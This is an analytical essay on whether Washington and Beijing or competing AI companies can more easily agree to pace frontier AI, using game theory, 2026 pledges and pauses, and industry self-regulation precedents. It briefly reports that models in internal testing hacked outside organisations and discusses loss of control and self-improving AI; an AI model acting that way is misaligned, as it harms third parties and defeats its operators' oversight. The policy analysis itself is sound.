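# US-China coordination on advanced AI: whether two governments can agree more easily than competing companies

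## The two routes to restraint and the problem both must solve

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. Private companies in the United States and China do most of that work. The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google; Meta and Elon Musk's xAI also train large models. The main Chinese developers are Baidu, Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu. In *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student prize essay for the China Focus blog, Charlie Andrade estimates that perhaps two dozen organisations across the two countries hold the chips and trained models at the frontier. The two governments influence these companies through money, export controls and, in the American case, an unpublished licensing arrangement for new models, which the Center for American Progress describes as secret but real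 in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

Calls for restraint grew in 2026. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were testing internally had hacked outside organisations. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international efforts to pace frontier AI development. Pacing means deliberately slowing development, and a pause is a form of pacing that stops it temporarily. The main concern in the letter was loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions and the operators cannot stop them.

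AI developers could promise one another to limit or align their conduct, with no law to compel them. Or Washington and Beijing could reach an agreement, anything from an oral statement by the two presidents to a binding treaty, and then make their companies comply. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in a Hoover Institution working paper, describes two barely controlled AI races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. Each route to restraint would have to slow one of these races.

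In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, proposed starting with the companies. Each developer would admit outside evaluators, developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek coordination with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". He allowed that the steps might come out of order, and that some coordination among companies faces legal obstacles and would need government support. Whether companies or governments go first, developers in more than one country have to comply. Anthropic has argued, in a passage that the Council on Foreign Relations quotes in *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*, that a meaningful slowdown would require several well-funded labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and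 be able to verify that the others had stopped. An agreement among American companies alone would leave out DeepSeek and Alibaba, and a treaty would still depend on developers obeying it.

### From talk to limits on development

The word "agreement" covers undertakings of very different weight. The table arranges them from the least demanding to the most.

| Step | What each party undertakes | What it gives up |
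|---|---|---|
| Talking | To meet and compare views of the risks | Time, and a little secrecy |
| Warning of incidents | To tell the other side about a serious AI accident or attack | The option of hiding its own failures |
| Common tests before release | To run agreed tests on a new model before the public can use it | Some speed, and some knowledge of how its models perform |
| Limits on use | To keep AI out of certain tasks, or a human in charge of them | Some military or commercial uses |
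| Limits on development | To train more slowly, to stay below an agreed size, or to stop for a time | Part of any lead it has or hopes for |

The two governments have worked mostly on the less demanding steps. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a regular dialogue (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected them to exchange methods for testing models before release and spoke of a direct channel for incident alerts (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Among companies, the closest equivalent to the testing step is Anthropic's pledge to admit evaluators.

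The order is rough, because a promise that nobody checks is easy to make wherever it falls in the order. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that a human must control the decision to use a nuclear weapon. Two years later, according to Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Donald Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Both agreements are limits on use. But the Lima statement was brief and non-binding, and it required less of either government than a shared laboratory test would have, because engineers who run common tests must first agree on what to measure and then show one another the results.

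Much of the disagreement among specialists arises because they have different steps in mind. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wanted the dialogue to aim at constraints on Chinese AI development and "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities". *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, published by Brookings, objects that this would treat a conversation about reducing risk as an arms control negotiation. The industry analyst Paul Triolo, whom Brookings also cites, thinks the talks could set up a mechanism for managing crises. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) asks for even less, arguing that it matters far more for both countries to get better at safety than for them to do the same things. One person can call a deal feasible, meaning a hotline, and another can call a deal hopeless, meaning a pause, without contradicting each other. Claims that governments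 will find agreement "easier" or "harder" than companies therefore mean little unless they specify the step.

### Why both sides race when both would rather not

Limits on development raise a problem that can be stated exactly using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Two parties, either companies or governments, each decide once whether to restrain their development of frontier AI or to race, without knowing the other's decision. In each cell below, the first number is this side's payoff and the second is the other side's, and higher is better. The figures are illustrative, not measured.

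| | Other side restrains | Other side races |
|---|---|---|
| **This side restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **This side races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose that if one side shows restraint, the other gets 3 for restraint and 5 for racing, perhaps because a lone racer captures the market or a military lead. If one side races, the other gets 0 for restraint and 1 for racing. In this situation, known as the prisoner's dilemma, racing is better whatever the other side does, so both race and get 1, although each would have preferred the 3 from mutual restraint.

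Exchanging promises beforehand does not help, because promises don't change the payoffs, and a party that believes the other's promise can still gain by breaking its own. If someone can impose a penalty of more than 2 on any party that races, a lone racer ends up with less than 3 and a party that races against another racer ends up with less than 0, so both choose restraint. Repeated play can create a kind of penalty, because a party that cheats now may lose the other's cooperation later.

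*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) applies this kind of reasoning to AI companies and names five factors that make cooperation among them more likely. Four correspond to numbers in the table: shared upside (a reward above 3 for mutual restraint), low advantage (a prize below 5 for racing alone), low exposure (a result above 0 for restraining alone) and shared downside (a result below 1 when everybody races). The fifth is high trust, which is a belief about what the other side will do. In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, that belief doesn't change which choice is better, because racing gives a better result whatever the other side does.

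### When racing alone is dangerous too

If a race endangers everybody, including the winner, the lone racer's payoff falls, say from 5 to 2. For example, if racing has an 85% chance of going well, worth 5, and a 15% chance of catastrophe, worth minus 15, the average payoff is 2. The same catastrophe would also lower the payoffs of 0 and 1, but the example leaves them unchanged for simplicity. This is harmless as long as a second racer adds little to the danger.

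If the other side restrains itself, a party now does better to restrain itself too, with a payoff of 3 rather than 2. If the other side races, a party still does better to race, with a payoff of 1 rather than 0. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable. Neither side wants to cheat a partner it expects to keep its word, but each lacks confidence in the other. Game theorists call this an assurance problem, or a trust dilemma. With these payoffs, a party does better to restrain itself if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

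Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that states racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, face a problem of this second kind. They borrow two premises from advocates of a race, that the first state to succeed gains a decisive military advantage and that every state knows this. On those premises, a rival has reason to attack before the project is finished. A system strong enough to defeat a superpower could also destroy the state that built it, if that state lost control. Even if the state kept control, the system would give a few people at home enough power to overturn democratic government. Katzke and Futerman therefore rank mutual restraint far above any race. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both restrain and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those payoffs, a state should restrain if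 it thinks the other has more than a one-in-nine chance of doing the same.

Because of that fraction, Katzke and Futerman can say that verification, the means by which each party checks on the other, need not be perfect. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, even perfect verification would only expose cheating unless a penalty followed.

Which of the two problems the parties face depends on what they believe. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models two states that must either pause or race, and assumes that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. The outcome depends on the size of one state's lead, the winner's advantage over the loser, the harm an uncontrolled system would do and the uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. If both states fear catastrophe enough, each pauses whatever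 the other does. If they fear it somewhat less, they face an assurance problem. If they are nearly level and each fears the other's victory more than catastrophe, a race is the only stable outcome. In another case, the leader pauses but the laggard carries on because it sees a small chance to overtake.

The states in this model act on the danger they perceive, so a frightening incident could move them from one situation to another even if the technology stayed the same. They may also perceive the danger differently. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) observes that so far only Washington appears to promote the idea of a race to superintelligence. If so, the two governments may not agree on what game they are playing.

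Official statements seldom show whether the two governments face an assurance problem or a prisoner's dilemma. The Center for American Progress reports that Bessent said in September 2026 that the United States cannot pause "because the Chinese won't pause". The remark fits either, because restraining alone is the worst outcome in both versions of the table. If Washington believed that China would pause, it would pause too in an assurance problem, but in a prisoner's dilemma it would only find racing more rewarding.

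### Two expectations about governments

Early writers who compared governments with private developers often pictured governments building AI. An essay on AI arms races from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, cites the view of Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, that governments would probably dominate the field in the long run because they could outspend any company. So far private firms have kept the lead, which the Asia Society, in *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, calls a first for a technology of such importance. The United States and China are trying to set limits on a technology they did not develop, and they lack the bureaucracy to do it. The comparison was still unresolved in 2019, when *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* listed as future work whether the problem changes with who develops AI and how many developers there are.

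One argument that governments will find agreement easier is that there are only two of them. Two governments that must deal with each other for decades can monitor and respond to each other in a way that a crowd of rival companies cannot. Andrade adds that governments can reach the companies below them. Trade controls had to cover some 50,000 exporters, he writes, whereas a rule on frontier AI concerns about twenty laboratories whose chief executives "can be summoned by name". A government can therefore impose penalties on its own firms that the firms can hardly impose on each other. Andrade also sees a common interest, since neither government benefits from a catastrophic AI failure on the other's soil. The Center for American Progress appeals more directly to self-interest, arguing that a rogue AI that spread chaos across China could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power. Andrade's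 comparison with trade gives reasons to think that the two governments could enforce a rule once they had one, but it does not show that they will agree on one. The small number of laboratories would also make an agreement among companies easier to arrange.

Some expect governments to find agreement harder than companies do because a state has more to lose. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that the United States, China and others invest so heavily in AI because it could amplify a state's power. A state that holds back alone may lose its security, while a company may lose its customers, and no authority stands above Washington and Beijing to punish a breach. Restraint would also save the two governments little. An article in Lawfare points out that a country that disarms can spend the resources on food or housing instead,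 but giving up frontier AI means giving up a source of ordinary wealth as well as of arms. Katzke and Futerman, who favour cooperation, illustrate the problem with American officials who see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence that they build, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if they do not. If the officials consider Chinese domination at least as bad as losing control, they will build, whereas few companies would see a competitor's success as that kind of threat.

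## What AI companies have promised one another, and where the promises stop

A company usually has less to fear from a rival's success than a state does, so companies should find it easier to hold back. Since 2024, developers have published many safety promises, but nearly all describe what one company will do with its own models, regardless of what its rivals do. As of 4 December 2026, no group of developers had announced that they would slow down together.

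### Promises made side by side

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Each promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below them. The commitments nominally limited development, but each company chose its own thresholds, judged for itself whether a model had crossed them, and was not accountable to the other signatories if it judged leniently.

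Zhipu was the only Chinese developer to sign in Seoul. In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including Zhipu and DeepSeek, signed their own Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, compared the two documents and found similar and sometimes identical language. Both groups promised to test their models for severe threats by attacking them (red-teaming), to be open about what the models could and could not do, and to set up internal bodies responsible for security. The Chinese companies promised more on data, critical infrastructure and open-source models, but they did not adopt the red lines central to the Seoul text. Singer suggests this may be because Beijing wanted to show that it was embracing AI and not overregulating it.

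Singer hoped that American and Chinese companies could put up "temporary scaffolding" until governments built something permanent. The similar wording of their commitments made this plausible, but apart from Zhipu, the American and Chinese companies had signed different documents for different sponsors, and no American company could point to a promise DeepSeek had made to it. The Chinese commitments are also weak evidence of what companies can do without a government, because a think tank under China's industry ministry announced them and an industry alliance guided by the ministry led the work. Singer notes that the alliance's earlier recommendations had laid the groundwork for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

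A company can rewrite a promise it has made only to the public. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards, graded in levels, for stronger models. Anthropic promised to define the fourth level before it reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under third-level safeguards, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had not kept this promise. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had replaced the 2023 text, and that its current policy did define the capabilities that would trigger the fourth level.

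The more important change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. That pledge had applied no matter what competitors did. Semafor reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

### Calls for a joint brake

In June 2026, Anthropic called for labs in several countries to stop together. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American, in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, that he did not think it was "a genuine call to slow down". But in an assurance problem, promising to stop if others stop is the sensible offer, provided someone can verify whether the others have stopped. Anthropic gave few details about how to verify this.

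The employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier", followed on 28 July. It asked for "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026), but did not ask the signatories' employers to slow down yet. Senior executives signed too, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). The signatories said they were writing to the government because no lab could step back by itself under "intense competitive pressure" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

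OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter as companies, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording. The companies differed on timing. OpenAI's statement, quoted in thezvi's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future". According to the Center for American Progress, Anthropic wanted the industry to adopt a lawful and verifiable mechanism "as soon as possible".

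In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei proposed three steps for pacing AI development but committed Anthropic to only one, admitting outside evaluators with the same access as an employee. He compared them to the supervisors that banking regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would check whether a company followed its announced safety practices, and would examine how it trained its models as well as the finished product. Amodei saw this as the step that would make any later promise about pace verifiable. He added that because laws take time, companies "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards" in the meantime (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*).

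Within days Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and said that OpenAI would admit evaluators on similar terms. He said the shift would have a cost but was worth it to maintain confidence in American companies, according to a Bloomberg story carried as Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026). Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* does not treat this as a full endorsement of the plan. Musk later said that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Mark Zuckerberg, who heads Meta, disagreed. On 15 September he implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown and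 pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns.

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) summarises their pledge as a commitment to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary and not enforceable in court, but it extended a form of Amodei's first step to Google and Meta, whose chiefs, unlike Altman, had not taken it up in public. The pledge does not limit how fast a company can train its next model.

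### The promises since October

In mid-October Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. On 15 October Anthropic announced terms with METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can demand narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted material.

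Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews the biological and chemical risks of Anthropic's models, needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own evaluators, which some experts regard as a threat to independence. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that the labs have done something useful but have not delivered the full employee-like access they promised, because they have intellectual property to hide. This is right by the standard of the September pledge, since an employee who trains models would know their architecture. But the METR agreement is still a real advance on the Seoul commitments, under which each company assessed its own work.

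On 30 November both companies went beyond evaluation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) set out principles for a federal law and described steps Anthropic had already taken alone. The company had planned to begin pretraining its next model in November but put this off until January, a delay of six weeks or more. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Amodei wanted the time to protect the model's weights (its trained parameters) from theft and to improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend). Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than a hundred others. Smaller research projects continued.

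Anthropic also began an experiment meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) argues that 14 days is hopelessly short. He supposes that it would take six more generations of models to get from the start of such a process to a dangerous level of capability. The voluntary rule would then add 84 days in all, and the proposed law would add 360 to 540.

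OpenAI's proposal of the same day was more ambitious and less definite. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The limits could rise over time, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. OpenAI suggested basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, and decided to publish its own results. But the company also said that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rival labs followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI and another leading developer had endorsed coordinated pacing four months earlier.

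Google did not do the same. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

### Pausing alone and pausing together

Developers did stop work several times in 2026, and it is easy to mistake these episodes for coordination.

| Company and time | What it held back | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic, summer 2026 | Training of new models | Their own models had broken into outside systems |
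| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Safety and security work |
| Anthropic, November 2026 to January 2027 | Pretraining of its next model | Security and alignment; no incident |

In the summer, each company paused because of its own failures, strengthened its safeguards and then largely restarted. A company would be foolish to keep training a model it could not contain, so these pauses reveal little about whether it would stop as part of an agreement. Anthropic's November delay is better evidence of willingness to accept a disadvantage, because nothing had gone wrong. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei's remark that six weeks is "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company leads by three months, a six-week delay uses up almost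 half its lead.

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical post on the blog Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay, because outsiders never saw the original date and won't see when pretraining begins. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share offering on 26 October. The blogger accepts that something in the schedule moved, since a false statement in the prospectus would have exposed the company to legal risk. Anthropic meanwhile kept releasing new products, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

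A joint pause would need a rule under which one company's problem leads the others to pause too. *Coordinated Pausing*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes one. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses certain work, and the other developers are told and pause related work as well. They resume only when agreed safety thresholds have been reached. In the loosest version, only public pressure enforces the scheme. In the stricter versions, developers sign an agreement, share a single auditor whose verdict on one company's model stops them all, or are required by law to pause.

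Under the stricter versions of the scheme, OpenAI's July incident could have stopped comparable work at Google and xAI. Instead, Amodei appealed in his September essay for every frontier company to act as if the incident "had happened to them". The 2026 pauses fell short of even the loosest version, because no company promised to stop when a competitor's model failed.

### What restraint costs a company

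A developer earns money by selling access to its newest models, and customers can move to a rival during a delay. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei said in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months. Delaying training sacrifices more than delaying a release, because the company has no finished model to sell later.

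Investors add to the pressure. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November after an offering that raised $81.3 billion, the largest in history according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). In its prospectus, Anthropic warned buyers that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Musk's xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its development and infrastructure. A company that has taken such money can still slow down, but it must justify the decision to investors who expected growth. According to Axios, roughly 40% of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI, so a slowdown would also hurt investors who own no shares in any developer.

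Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading when the November delay made headlines, according to *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). The rise is weak evidence that investors reward restraint, because they had known of a delay since the prospectus, and index funds had to buy the shares that day because a large index provider was adding them to its indexes.

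Employees' choices about where to work can strengthen or weaken a company's safety commitments. Amodei claims that many recruits choose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, and that other companies become interested in the practice once a few candidates tell them so. He calls this a race to the top, and it may explain why OpenAI matched the evaluator pledge within days. But employees' freedom to leave also weakens a pause, because a researcher who wants to train the next model can move to a company that is still training one. A company that matched a six-week delay would also lose six weeks, a greater sacrifice than the secrecy it gives up by matching a rival's evaluators. By early December, no competitor had announced such a delay.

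New entrants are even harder to bring in. Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If the leading American companies paused for a year, companies outside the agreement could catch up, and some of those publish their models for anyone to run. If a pact tried to prevent this by binding newcomers, they would see it as a cartel. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, already makes that complaint about Amodei's proposed law, which he says would let the incumbents write the rules and "close the club". Such pacts are also risky under competition law.

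### How numbers weaken a bargain

Suppose each party to an agreement keeps its word with probability 0.9, the parties decide independently, and one breach ends the deal. An agreement between two parties then survives with probability 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. With five parties the probability is 59%, and with ten it is 35%. This is the simplest reason to expect that an agreement between two governments is more likely to survive than one among many companies.

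The assumption of independence is unrealistic, because the same events tempt all the parties at once. For example, each party might keep its word with probability 0.99 in nine years out of ten, but with probability 0.09 in the tenth, when a newcomer makes a breakthrough. Each party still keeps its word 90% of the time on average, but an agreement among ten now has an 81% chance of surviving a year, only slightly less than the 88% for an agreement between two. If the main danger is a shock that hits everybody, adding parties lowers the chance of survival much less than the first calculation implies.

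Large groups are also harder to hold together because each party's restraint depends on what it expects of the others. In the assurance problem of the previous section, a party did better to restrain itself only if it thought the other was more than 50% likely to do the same. If the same threshold applies to a larger group, where a single racer spoils the result for everyone, each member will hold back only if it sees a better than 50% chance that all the others will. Suppose each member gives every other member a 90% chance of keeping its word, independently. In a group of seven, the chance that all six others hold back is 53%, so every member holds back. In a group of eight, the chance falls to 48%, so every member races. Adding an eighth company could therefore break an agreement that seven would have kept.

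Having more competitors can raise the danger even when there is no agreement between them. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model a race among n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability c, with every value between 0 and some maximum equally likely. The team then chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI would not cause a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

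Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the best team leads the next by a gap of Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ, which would get it slightly less than s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s, where e is its enmity toward the leader. The runner-up therefore stays behind as long as s is no greater than Δ/e. The leader chooses the most safety it can without provoking a challenge, which is Δ/e, or full safety if Δ/e exceeds 1. A smaller gap or greater enmity can make the race more dangerous by lowering the level of safety the leader chooses.

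Extra teams make races closer. If each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best two of n teams is 1/(n + 1). At total enmity, the average probability of disaster is 67% with two teams, 83% with five and 91% with ten. If enmity is only 0.5, the figures are 42%, 67% and 82%. On these assumptions, two bitter enemies run about the same risk as five competitors who mind losing half as much. A contest between two governments has the advantage of fewer parties, but loses it if the governments fear each other's victory much more than companies do. The percentages mean little, because nobody has measured enmity and real teams don't draw their capabilities at random.

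Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also find that ignorance can make a race safer. If two total enemies know neither their own capability nor the other's, the risk of disaster falls from 67% to 50%, because the leader can't cut safety to match the exact size of its lead. This bears on OpenAI's plan to publish its perplexity scores. Developers need a common measure to agree on thresholds, but until they agree, they can use the same scores to see how close their rivals are. Embedded evaluators avoid some of this problem if they report on safety practices but not on how capable the models are.

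### Two industries that regulated themselves

Chemical companies and nuclear operators both tried to police themselves after a disaster, with very different results.

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American chemical companies worried about new laws and public distrust, and by the end of the decade their trade association required its members to join a programme called Responsible Care. Members accepted codes on pollution, plant safety and dealings with local communities, but the association had no explicit penalties for those that fell short. Andrew King and Michael Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), compared the toxic emissions of members and non-members. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join, and members improved more slowly than non-members.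 Because companies chose whether to join, the comparison cannot prove that membership made any of them worse, but it fits the suspicion that some joined for the good name and left the expense to others.

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, a few months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Every operator belongs to it. Inspection teams, which include engineers on loan from other operators, visit each plant about every two years and grade it. The chief executives learn how their plants compare, and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance costs. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer over the following decade, but the federal regulator was also tightening its rules at the time, so the improvement can't all be attributed to INPO.

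Joseph Rees's study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from nuclear companies' belief that another accident at any plant could close plants everywhere. It also shows how much INPO's influence depended on the state. INPO inspectors criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then pressed the company's directors to change its leadership, and senior executives left.

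METR's staff inside Anthropic resemble INPO's inspectors more than anything in the early Responsible Care programme. But they inspect at the company's invitation, and an adverse report does not raise the company's insurance costs or bring in a regulator with an established power to shut it down. Most American electricity companies in the 1980s also had a regional monopoly, so an operator that closed a reactor for repairs did not lose its customers to a neighbouring one, whereas AI developers sell similar products to the same customers. Like the nuclear operators, AI developers are exposed to some extent to one another's accidents, since OpenAI's incident brought demands for rules on the whole industry. Amodei does not expect this shared risk to be enough. In his November essay, two months after asking companies to begin without a law, he argued that only a law could secure wide compliance.

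## What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

The law Amodei wants would not bind Chinese developers, but Washington and Beijing have exchanged promises about hacking, nuclear weapons and AI since 2015. None of these is a treaty, so neither government has a legal remedy if the other breaks a promise.

| Date and place | What the two sides agreed | Form | Can anyone check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
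| September 2015, Washington | Not to steal business secrets by hacking | Published by both governments | Partly: victims and security firms find intrusions |
| May 2024, Geneva | Nothing beyond the meeting itself | Separate statements | Nothing to check |
| November 2024, Lima | Humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Published by both governments | No |
| May 2026, Beijing | Nothing on AI, though the leaders discussed it | Nothing signed | Nothing to check |
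| September 2026, Washington | A dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents | Published by both governments, in different words | Each side will know whether the other attends and answers |
| November 2026, Shenzhen | "Joint guardrails" on AI | Trump's remarks to reporters | Not until there are terms |
| November 2026, Shenzhen | Humans must take part in military decisions that use AI | A television interview with Bessent | No |

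### The promise not to steal business secrets

In September 2015 Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking, or knowingly support such theft, to give its companies an advantage. The agreement did not prohibit spying on the other government. Ministers were to meet twice a year to review how each side handled the other's requests for help against cybercrime, and officials could use a hotline to resolve requests that got stuck. Obama had some leverage because his officials had let it be known that they were preparing sanctions on Chinese companies, and American prosecutors had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in 2014.

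Outsiders could partly measure compliance, because victims find intruders in their networks and security firms compare the traces. The security firm FireEye tracked 72 groups that it linked to China and reported in *Red Line Drawn* (2016) that the number of networks they had broken into fell from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016. But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, and FireEye attributed it partly to Xi's military reforms and to American exposure of the hackers. Some groups may also have become better at hiding. Another security firm, CrowdStrike, reported that hackers tied to China targeted seven technology and drug companies in the weeks after the announcement, starting the next day.

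The improvement did not last. In March 2018 the US Trade Representative concluded that China was still hacking American companies for commercial gain. That November Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. By then the two countries were fighting a tariff war, so Beijing had less to lose by offending Washington. At best, the agreement contributed to two or three years of reduced theft, even though it was specific, both sides had published it and private companies were looking for breaches. A promise about how a developer trains its models would be harder to check, because a breach would not leave evidence on a victim's computers.

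### Unanswered calls, Geneva and Lima

The two governments have had hotlines for decades, but China has sometimes not answered. They agreed on a line between their presidents in 1998. In May 1999, after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, President Jiang Zemin waited a week before taking a call from Bill Clinton. Kurt Campbell, then Biden's chief adviser on Asia, complained in 2021 that the hotlines had rung for hours in an empty room.

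In February 2023, on the day an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart. Beijing declined, and its defence ministry later said the United States had not created a proper atmosphere for dialogue. China had already suspended several military talks in August 2022 to protest a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House. American officials value a hotline most in a crisis, but Beijing has tended to withdraw contact to show displeasure. A serious AI incident would probably cause the kind of anger that led Beijing to refuse Austin's call.

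When Biden and Xi met in California in November 2023, they agreed to restore high-level military contacts and to hold government talks on AI. Officials met for a day in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round while Biden was in office. Also in 2024, each country co-sponsored the other's non-binding UN resolution on AI.

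The Lima statement of November 2024 went further, because both governments' published accounts of the meeting included the same commitment to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. Washington had already adopted this rule in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review and had since urged China and Russia to match it, so only China's agreement was new. That agreement probably did not change China's behaviour, since there is no sign that Beijing planned to let a machine launch its missiles. Neither government can inspect the other's nuclear command system to verify compliance.

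### Beijing in May, Washington in September

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. In Beijing in May, they discussed guardrails for AI but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). They did agree to set up boards for trade and investment.

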